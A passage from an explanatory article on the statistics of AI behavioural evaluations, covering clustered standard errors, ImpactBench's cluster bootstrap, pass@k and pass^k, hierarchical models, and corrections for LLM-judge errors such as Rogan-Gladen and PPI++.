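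| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H is the most informative of the three by this measure, although DROP has nearly three times as many questions. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, compared with about three for RACE-H, and DROP's results are also more strongly correlated within a passage. The ratios don't apply to conversation tests, which have different clusters and correlations.

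Conversations can also belong to clusters at more than one level. In ImpactBench, each scenario has a version with a teenage user and a version with an adult, and each metric has three scenarios. Clustering by scenario accounts for the similarity between the two versions but treats the three scenarios as unrelated, even though a model that tends to use pet names for users will probably do so in all three. It is safer to cluster by the largest unit that the evaluator regards as a sample from a wider set, which here is the metric.

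### ImpactBench's cluster bootstrap

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cluster by metric, using a bootstrap instead of a formula. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the metrics into groups by benchmark and polarity. KORA, for example, has one group of 56 positive metrics and another of 74 negative ones.
2. From each group, draw as many metrics as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some metrics come up twice or more and others not at all.
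3. For every metric drawn, take all 60 of its conversations (three scenarios, two ages and ten models).
4. Recalculate the pass rate from these conversations.
5. Repeat the process 10,000 times, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the resulting rates. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Across the ten models, the pass rate on positive metrics was 68.7%, with a bootstrap interval of 66.2% to 71.0%. The usual formula, which treats all 27,600 positive conversations as unrelated, gives a margin of about 0.55 points in each direction, or roughly 68.2% to 69.2%. The bootstrap interval is more than four times as wide, about the width that 1,400 unrelated conversations would give.

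The third step draws whole metrics, which keeps related results together. If a resample includes a hard metric twice, all 60 of its conversations count twice. An ordinary bootstrap would draw individual conversations and mix results from hundreds of metrics in every resample, so the resampled rates would hardly vary.

The first step gives every resample the same 26 benchmarks in the same proportions, so the interval does not reflect how the result might change with a different choice of benchmarks. Two benchmarks have only one negative metric each, so the bootstrap draws that metric every time and in effect treats its pass rate as exact. This hardly affects the overall negative rate, since each of these metrics supplies only 60 of the 20,940 conversations, but it would matter more in an average that weighted every benchmark equally.

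Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe the intervals as conditional on the saved conversations and verdicts. The intervals therefore do not include the uncertainty from rerunning the simulated user or the judge. Separating the variation between scenarios from the variation between runs of the same scenario helps show how serious this omission is.

### Variation between scenarios and between runs

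A model can behave differently each time it faces the same situation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of statistical methods for handling this variation, attributes it to random sampling of the model's words, to hardware, to the test environment and to the evaluation procedure. In a conversation test, the simulated user's messages also vary between runs.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive how much these differences contribute to the standard error. Suppose a test has $M$ scenarios, drawn independently from a wider pool, and runs each one $N$ times. As before, $p_i$ is the chance that the model passes scenario $i$ on any given run. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $p_i$ across the pool. The observed rate on one scenario varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/N$, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the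 average of this run variance over the pool. The overall pass rate then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \overline{\sigma^2}}{M}, \qquad \overline{\sigma^2} = \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{N}.$$

The derivation uses the law of total variance. If the scenarios are fixed, only the run results vary, and the mean of $M$ independent rates has a variance equal to their average variance divided by $M$. With unlimited runs of each scenario, the run noise would vanish, but the average of the $p_i$ would still depend on which scenarios were in the test. The choice of scenarios contributes a variance of $\tau^2/M$, which is added to the variance from the runs.

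Milletarì and Kundu explain how $p_i$ varies using a pool with two kinds of task. Three quarters of the tasks have a 20% chance of success and one quarter have an 80% chance, so the average is 35%. The variance between tasks, $\tau^2$, is 0.0675, and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.16. These add up to 0.2275, which equals $0.35 \times 0.65$. The sum always equals $p(1-p)$ for pass-or-fail results, so if each scenario has one run and the scenarios are unrelated, the formula reduces to the ordinary $p(1-p)/M$. The ordinary formula is wrong only when an evaluator repeats scenarios and counts every run as a new scenario.

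To measure the size of the error, Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's chance of success at random between 0% and 100%. The success rate over all 400 runs was 48.25%. When they kept the runs grouped by task, the standard error was 0.073, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 63%. When they pooled the runs as if each came from a different task, the standard error was 0.025 and the interval about 43% to 53%.

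The run noise alone had a standard error of 0.020. That is the right figure for conclusions about these 20 tasks only, while conclusions about tasks of this kind need 0.073. The pooled figure of 0.025 is wrong for both. When Milletarì and Kundu extended the simulation to 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the grouped one levelled off because the test still had only 20 tasks. Even with unlimited runs, the grouped standard error could not be expected to fall much below 0.065.

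ImpactBench's bootstrap interval already includes some of the noise between runs, because it resamples metrics and chance differences between runs push the metrics' observed rates further apart. The interval doesn't account for shifts that affect every metric at once. A different model playing the user, or a more lenient judge, could move the whole pass rate outside it. Because ImpactBench ran each scenario once per model, its data can't show how much of the interval's width comes from run noise.

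### New scenarios or more repeats

An evaluator who can run 1,000 conversations could use 1,000 scenarios once each, ten scenarios 100 times each, or anything in between. The table below applies the variance formula to a pool of scenarios whose chances of passing are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For this pool, $\tau^2$ is 1/12, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 1/6, and the correlation within a scenario is one third.

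| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error for all scenarios of this kind | Standard error for these scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |

If writing new scenarios takes no effort, it is always better to use a conversation on a new scenario than to repeat an existing one when drawing conclusions about a wider pool. Only the total number of runs matters for conclusions about a fixed set of scenarios.

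Miller uses the same evenly spread pool to calculate the benefit of repeats when the number of questions can't grow. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half with only one run of each. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Writing and checking a scenario usually does cost something. If it costs $c$ times as much as running one conversation, the standard error for a given budget is smallest at about

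$$N = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\tau^2}}$$

runs per scenario. In the evenly spread pool the fraction is 2, so if a scenario costs as much as eight conversations, the best number of runs is four. When a language model writes the scenarios for a few cents and nobody checks them, one run each is hard to beat for estimating an overall rate. Repeats are still useful for other purposes. They show whether a failure recurs, and without at least two runs of some scenarios an evaluator can't separate the two parts of the variance.

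These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent draws from one pool. Milletarì and Kundu note that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Fifty near-copies of the enrolment-deadline scenario would count as 50 scenarios in the formula but might provide little more information than one.

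Evaluators can also remove run noise by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, but Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at the lower temperature. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below becomes 0%. The run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can also change. If the chances run from one third to 100%, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, even though the model itself has not changed.

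### Passing at least once and passing every time

A pass rate of 70% could mean that the model passes every scenario 70% of the time, or that it always passes 70% of the scenarios and never passes the rest. Two measures that use repeated runs distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at the same scenario passes. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ pass. For a scenario with pass chance $p$,

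$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Evaluators have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If $C$ of $N$ runs passed and $k$ is no larger than $N$, the unbiased estimators, which are right on average over many repeats of the test, are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

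There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ runs out of $N$. The first estimator is the share of those choices that include at least one pass, and the second is the share that contain only passes.

Suppose a model passes 7 of 10 runs and $k$ is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. Only one of them contains all three failures, so pass@3 is $119/120$, or 99%. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven passes, so pass^3 is $35/120$, or 29%.

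Cubing the observed rate is simpler and gives $0.7^3$, or 34%, but this shortcut is too high on average. For example, if a scenario with a 50% pass chance is run twice, the true value of pass^2 is 25%. The model passes neither run a quarter of the time, one run half of the time and both runs a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these cases, a weighted average of 37.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 0% and 100%, a weighted average of 25%. The shortcut overestimates because it can in effect count the same run as two separate attempts.

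Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for one task:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \Big(\sum_{r=0}^{k} u_r\,p^{2k-r}\Big) - p^{2k}, \qquad u_r = \binom{N-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Here $u_r$ is the probability that two random choices of $k$ runs have exactly $r$ runs in common. With 10 runs, $k = 3$ and a 70% chance of passing each run, the standard error is 22 points, compared with 14 points for the ordinary pass rate. An estimate of 29% for a single scenario is therefore very rough, so evaluators need to average over many scenarios.

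The correct way to average pass^k across scenarios is to calculate it for each scenario first and then average the results. For example, if a model always passes one scenario and passes another 40% of the time, its pass^3 is 100% on the first and 6% on the second, which averages to 53%. Cubing its average pass rate of 70% would instead give 34%.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after additional reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. The ordinary success rate rose by between 4 and 15 points in each of five areas. But there was no clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20, since the 95% intervals for both differences included zero. The estimates of pass^k rose more noticeably. This suggests that the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes and did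 little to help it solve new ones.

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. It is the wrong measure for a behaviour that must never fail, because a model that protects a user's private information in only one conversation out of five still has a pass@10 of 89%. Pass^k suits such behaviours because it counts a set of $k$ attempts as a success only if every attempt succeeds. The same model's pass^10 is practically zero.

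Pass^k can't prove that a model never fails. If all 20 runs pass, the estimate is 100% for every $k$ up to 20 and its estimated standard error is zero, which is misleading in the same way as the zero-width interval for a perfect score. The evaluator also needs an upper bound on the failure rate, such as the one given by the rule of three. Estimating pass^k directly takes at least $k$ runs per scenario, so 20 runs give no direct estimate of pass^100. ImpactBench can't provide pass^k for any $k$ above 1, because a model's six conversations on a metric come from six different scenario versions.

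### Error bars with other meanings

Evaluators also report variation that does not come from resampling scenarios or metrics. In Anthropic's published Bloom results, the error bars are the standard deviation of the elicitation rate over three repetitions of a 100-run test. They reflect both the choice of scenarios and run noise if each repetition used newly written scenarios, as Bloom normally does, but only run noise if the repetitions reused the same scenarios.

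Three repetitions are too few to measure this variation well. Suppose the elicitation rates are 40%, 44% and 48%. The average is 44% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so an error bar of one standard deviation each way runs from 40% to 48%. A 95% interval for the long-run average also has to allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With three values, it extends 2.5 standard deviations each way, from 34% to 54%. Three repetitions can also agree closely by luck and produce a tiny error bar. A rate near 50% measured from 100 unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone, so a much shorter bar is not good evidence of a more precise result.

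Variation across models is different again. Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, tested 13 models on 245 tasks in which an attacker tampers with the tools, messages or requests that the model works with. The average attack success rate was 46.6% for financial analysis and 30.3% for web search, and a statistical test found a significant difference among the five areas they covered ($F = 6.68$, $\eta^2 = 0.308$). These figures match an analysis with 65 data points, one for each model in each area:

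$$\eta^2 = \frac{4 \times 6.68}{4 \times 6.68 + 60} = 0.308.$$

The test therefore compares the differences among the areas with the spread across models, but does not account for how the results might change with different tasks. In financial analysis, the 13 models' rates have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, which gives the average a standard error of 2.0 points. But all the models were tested on the same 53 tasks. If each attack worked either on every model or on none, the standard error from the choice of tasks would be 6.9 points, and adding models would not reduce it.

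The truth is probably somewhere in between, but some attacks in the benchmark work almost regardless of the model. Zong and colleagues report that one type, which forges identity information, succeeded every time against all 13 models, while attacks that try to gain remote access succeeded 13% of the time. An area's average therefore depends heavily on its mix of attacks. The results are good evidence that these models were more vulnerable on these financial tasks than on these web searches, but weaker evidence that the same difference holds for financial tasks and web searches in general.

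### Hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap correct the uncertainty of an average without describing how the results came about. A hierarchical model does describe this, by giving each scenario, metric or person its own effect and assuming that these effects come from a common distribution. A simple version for model $j$ on scenario $i$ is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \omega^2),$$

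where $a_j$ is the model's general tendency to pass, $b_i$ is how easy the scenario is, and $\omega$ describes how much the scenarios differ. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which keeps every predicted pass rate between 0% and 100%. Further terms can represent metrics, benchmarks or judges.

*LearnLM* (2024), which describes Google's work on adapting its Gemini models for teaching, uses hierarchical regressions to account for repeated measurements. Participants playing learners talked to each system several times, and each expert assessed each system several times. A generous expert would raise many ratings at once, so treating the ratings as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

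Keller and colleagues recommend adding a family of these models, called generalized linear mixed models, to evaluators' usual methods. According to NIST, mixed models give estimates of generalized accuracy similar to a simple average, often with narrower confidence intervals. They also estimate how difficult each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the language models' results.

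They can also split the variance in the way described above. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models' performance varied less from run to run but more from question to question. In a behavioural test, the pattern on the table questions would point to a few situations that reliably cause trouble, and the pattern on the logic questions would point to unpredictable behaviour in many situations.

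Hierarchical models are especially useful for small groups, because they combine each group's own result with the results of the others. This is called partial pooling. In a simplified form, the estimate for a metric with observed rate $\hat{p}_m$ is

$$w\,\hat{p}_m + (1-w)\,\bar{p}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average over all metrics, $\tau^2$ is now the variance between metrics and $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance of one metric's rate. Suppose the average is 70% and the metrics' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a model passes one of six conversations on a metric, and these conversations are otherwise unrelated, $w$ is about 0.59 and the estimate is 39% instead of the observed 17%. If it passes 10 of 60, the observed rate is the same, but $w$ is 0.93 and the estimate is 20%.

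Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average across many metrics, since an extreme result from six conversations is often partly due to chance. But it can be a poor choice for a safety evaluation, because it will understate the problem if one metric covers a dangerous behaviour that the model does show most of the time. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates.

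The adjustment also depends on the metrics being similar enough that results on one help estimate results on another. This is plausible for several metrics about emotional dependence, but it is less clear that a model's results on those metrics help estimate the quality of its legal advice. The adjustment also assumes a normal distribution, which fits badly if a model always passes most scenarios and always fails the rest. NIST acknowledges that mixed models rely on more assumptions than simple averages, but notes that they also provide ways to check some of those assumptions, which can expose flaws in a benchmark's design.

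Many hierarchical models are Bayesian and so require priors, including one for how much the scenarios or metrics differ. With only five or six clusters, the data provide little information about that variation, and the prior can strongly affect the width of the interval. Arawjo chose conventional frequentist methods for evalstats, while agreeing that Bayesian methods are appealing for small samples.

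For an overall pass rate with dozens of clusters or more, a clustered standard error or a cluster bootstrap is usually enough and is much easier to explain than a hierarchical model. A hierarchical model is worth the extra assumptions when the evaluator wants estimates for many small groups, or when conversations belong to overlapping clusters, as in *LearnLM*, where participants and experts each dealt with every system.

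## Errors made by the judge

All the formulas so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but judges make mistakes. These mistakes usually don't cancel out across conversations, so a pass rate can have a narrow interval around the wrong value.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true passes that it labels as passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it labels as failures. In practice, a "true" pass is one that human experts would pass.

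### How errors distort a pass rate

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. In this section, $p$ is the pass rate that the judge would report over an unlimited number of conversations. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the true passes and wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of the true failures, so

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8, a model with a true pass rate of 90% appears to have a pass rate of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 83%. A model with a true pass rate of 60% appears to have one of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 62%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 30 points to 21.

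Rearranging the formula gives $p = (1-q_0) + (q_1+q_0-1)\theta$, so every measured gap between models is the true gap multiplied by $q_1+q_0-1$, which is 0.7 here. This factor, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In this example, the measured rate is too low when the true rate is above 67% and too high when it is below.

Running more conversations does not correct the bias caused by the judge's errors. If the true rate is 90% but the judge's errors lower the observed rate to 83%, the 95% interval with 4,854 conversations, the number per model in ImpactBench, runs from 82% to 84% and excludes the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated tests of 1,000 items scored by a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on the raw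 rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled out.

The same judge can also overstate a model's pass rate on positive metrics and understate it on negative ones. Suppose the judge detects a behaviour in 95% of the conversations that contain it and wrongly reports it in 20% of those that do not. On positive metrics, where the presence of the behaviour is a pass, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.8. On negative metrics, where the absence of the behaviour is a pass, the two numbers swap. A model with a true pass rate of 65% on both kinds of metric would appear to pass 69% of the time on positive metrics and 54% on negative ones. Evaluators therefore need separate error rates for positive and negative metrics.

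### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example above, it turns 83% back into 90% and 62% back into 60%. It can also give impossible rates. With the same judge, an observed rate of 95% becomes 107%, because of either chance or wrong estimates of the judge's error rates.

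Evaluators estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a group of conversations that both humans and the judge have labelled. If the set contains $m_1$ true passes and $m_0$ true failures, and the judge has also scored $n$ other conversations, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}.$$

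The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the calibration set. Dividing by $J$ makes all three larger, so a poor judge gives a wide interval.

For their 95% interval, Lee and colleagues make three small adjustments that improve its coverage in small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, and about two passes and two failures to the main test. They then move the centre of the interval by

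$$2z^2\left[\theta\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} - (1-\theta)\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right], \qquad z = 1.96,$$

and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose a judge passes 830 of 1,000 conversations, and in a human-labelled set it correctly classifies 90 of 100 true passes and 80 of 100 true failures. The Wilson interval for the raw pass rate runs from 81% to 85%. The interval corrected for the judge's errors is much wider, from 83% to 100%, but it contains the true rate of 90%. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which would fall only to 3.9 with an unlimited number of judged conversations, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

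If the conversations form clusters, an evaluator can instead resample whole metrics in both the test set and the calibration set and recalculate the corrected rate each time.

### How many human labels, and of which kind

The two halves of the calibration set are not equally useful. If a model passes most of its conversations, an error in the estimated sensitivity affects most of the results, and an error in the specificity affects only a few. For judges with few errors, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

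$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}\; m_1.$$

In the example, this means labelling about 155 true passes and 45 true failures, which lowers the standard error from 4.3 to 3.6 points with the same 200 labels. Because the error rates are not yet known, the procedure begins with a pilot of perhaps ten conversations of each kind and uses the results to divide the remaining labels.

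The evaluator doesn't know which conversations are true failures until a human has labelled them. If the model fails 10% of the time, finding 45 failures by random sampling takes about 450 labels. Searching among the conversations that the judge marked as failures would be quicker, but it would fill the calibration set with correct detections and false alarms and leave out the failures the judge missed. The evaluator would have to reweight the results to correct for this.

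Since the correction needs human labels anyway, an evaluator could drop the judge and calculate the pass rate from the labels alone. The variance would then be $\theta(1-\theta)/m$ for $m$ labels. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, with unlimited judged conversations and a large random calibration set, Lee and colleagues show that the corrected judge does better only when

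$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

A judge that is right 95% of the time improves on human labels alone when the true pass rate is between about 6% and 94%. At 90% accuracy, the range shrinks to 17–83%, and below about 85% accuracy the judge never improves on human labels alone. This is a problem for behavioural tests, where good models often have pass rates close to 100% and judges are often less accurate than in these examples.

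### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also corrects the pass rate, but doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator subtracts the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate on the labelled conversations, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the rest. If humans pass 88% of the labelled conversations, and the judge passes 82% of them and 83% of the rest, the corrected rate is $83 + 6$, or 89%.

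A refined version, PPI++, uses only part of the judge's information when the judge is unreliable:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the human pass rate on the calibration set, and $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the calibration set and on the remaining conversations. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based on the human labels alone. Evaluators choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the estimate's variance, so with enough data a weak judge hardly worsens the estimate.

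Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the smallest variance possible for pass-or-fail data without further assumptions. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

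Another test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three match-ups involving Claude Opus 4, and human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons, 41 to 49 per match-up, formed the calibration sets. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. The usual formula, applied to the human votes alone, would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, that they seem to have added almost nothing to the human votes.

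Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains unbiased when the calibration set has a different true pass rate from the test set. Suppose an evaluator calibrates on an old model with a true rate of 90% and then tests a new one with a true rate of 60%, using the judge from the first example. On the old model, the judge's average is 7 points too low. Basic prediction-powered inference therefore adds 7 points to the judge's 62% for the new model and gives 69%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 60%.

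This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, though the proportion of true passes may differ. If the new model's failures are subtler and specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the judge's pass rate is 70% and the correction raises it to 71%, slightly further from the true rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length or style may affect the judge, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

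If people can label a random sample of the conversations under test, PPI++ is the better choice, because the calibration set then comes from those same conversations and PPI++ gives narrower intervals. Rogan-Gladen is useful when an evaluator has to reuse old labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 80%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for model A, whose failures are polite and easy to miss, and 0.9 for model B, whose failures are blatant. The measured pass rate is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.3$, or 82%, for model A and $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 78%, for model B. Model A scores higher only because the judge misses more of its failures.

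Correcting both models with the average specificity of 0.8 would give rates of 83% and 77%, widening the false gap from 4 points to more than 5. This happens because dividing by $J$ enlarges the part of the gap that comes from the judge as well as any real difference. Only correcting each model with its own error rates would bring both back to 80%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with an answer key. By that key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, its $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

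| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

None of the four methods works well with a judge this poor. The raw verdicts and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that exclude zero. Using separate error rates removes this false certainty, but the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ puts the right model ahead but overestimates its lead, and the interval also misses the true difference.

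Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model and checking the difference, $\Delta J$, before sharing a calibration set. A difference clearly above or below zero is a reason not to share, but one near zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero with both judges that Fiedler tried, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were almost equally accurate.

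$\Delta J$ can be zero even when the judge's error rates differ greatly between two models. If the sensitivity and specificity are 0.95 and 0.7 for one model and 0.7 and 0.95 for the other, $J$ is 0.65 for both. If the true rate is 80% for both, the measured rates would be 82% for the first model and 57% for the second. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler advises publishing both with intervals.

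Regression can describe more of the possible causes at once. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian generalised linear models that predict a score from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a human or a language model, and properties of the response, such as its length or the model that wrote it. A simple model of this kind for the probability $p_{jg}$ that grader $g$ passes a conversation with target model $j$ is

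$$\log\frac{p_{jg}}{1-p_{jg}} = a_j + d_j\,x_g + b\,\ell,$$

where $x_g$ is 1 for a language-model judge and 0 for a human, and $\ell$ is the length of the response. The term $a_j$ describes how often humans pass model $j$, and $d_j$ describes how much more lenient or strict the judge is with that model. In the earlier example, with length left out, $d_j$ is about $+0.13$ for model A and $-0.12$ for model B. If $d_j$ were the same for every model, the judge would be equally lenient with all of them on the log-odds scale.

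The regression estimates the judge's leniency together with the models' pass rates and gives an interval for each. Further terms could test whether the judge favours models from its own developer, or whether it fails only in one language. The data must still include human grades for every target model, because nothing else can distinguish a lenient judge from a well-behaved model. Partially pooling the $d_j$ can reduce the number of grades needed for each model, but it tends to understate extreme values.

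### How reliable ImpactBench's judge is

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge the same 240 conversations three times, with nothing changed between runs. The sample included one positive and one negative metric from each of six benchmarks. All three verdicts agreed for 82.5% of the conversations, and any two runs agreed on 88.3% on average.

Part of any agreement comes from chance. Two judges that each passed 95% of conversations at random would agree about 90% of the time without reading a word. Kappa adjusts for this:

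$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more.

| Metrics | All three runs agreed | Average pair agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
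|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75.0% | 83.3% | 0.653 |
| Negative | 90.0% | 93.3% | 0.815 |
| All | 82.5% | 88.3% | 0.731 |

The judge was less consistent on positive metrics, but the sample had only six metrics of each polarity, so the difference may come from the particular metrics in it. The judge's consistency is good enough for averages over thousands of conversations but poor for single metrics. If two runs agree on 88.3% of conversations and the disagreements are independent, rejudging a model's six conversations on a metric would change at least one verdict about half the time.

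A judge can be consistently wrong, so checking its accuracy means comparing its verdicts with people's. Ten experts from within the project reviewed 87 verdicts. They agreed with 70, disagreed with six and were unsure about 11. They therefore agreed with 80% of the verdicts if unsure answers count as disagreement, or 92% if those answers are left out. The experts also rated the judge's explanations, and seeing its verdicts may have made them more likely to agree.

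Nineteen outside experts gave 297 verdicts of their own on conversations from 18 metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Only four metrics had conversations rated by several experts, with nine conversations each. All four come from HumaneBench, which tests whether chatbots put users' wellbeing first. If the 83.3% refers to these 36 conversations, the judge agreed with the majority on 30 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 68% to 92% before allowing for clustering by metric.

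An agreement rate does not show which way the errors go, and this matters a great deal for the correction. Suppose half of the reviewed conversations were true passes, which would fit the reported kappa. Sensitivity and specificity must then add up to about 1.67, but many combinations do. ImpactBench's overall pass rate on positive metrics, 68.7%, could correspond to very different true rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate |
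|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 61% |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 78% |
| 0.72 | 0.95 | 96% |

These corrections are only illustrations, since four metrics can't represent all 460 positive ones. But they show that the published interval of 66.2% to 71.0% is a poor guide to the true rate, because it reflects only uncertainty from the choice of metrics. A proper correction would need far more labels, for example 100 for each of the ten models and each polarity, or 2,000 in total.

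### What correction means when experts disagree

On the four metrics with several reviewers, pairs of experts gave the same answer between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538. Agreement was lowest on whether a model had supported the user's learning step by step. The experts must have had more than two answers to choose from, because alpha can't be positive at 44.4% agreement with only two. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from answers such as "unsure".

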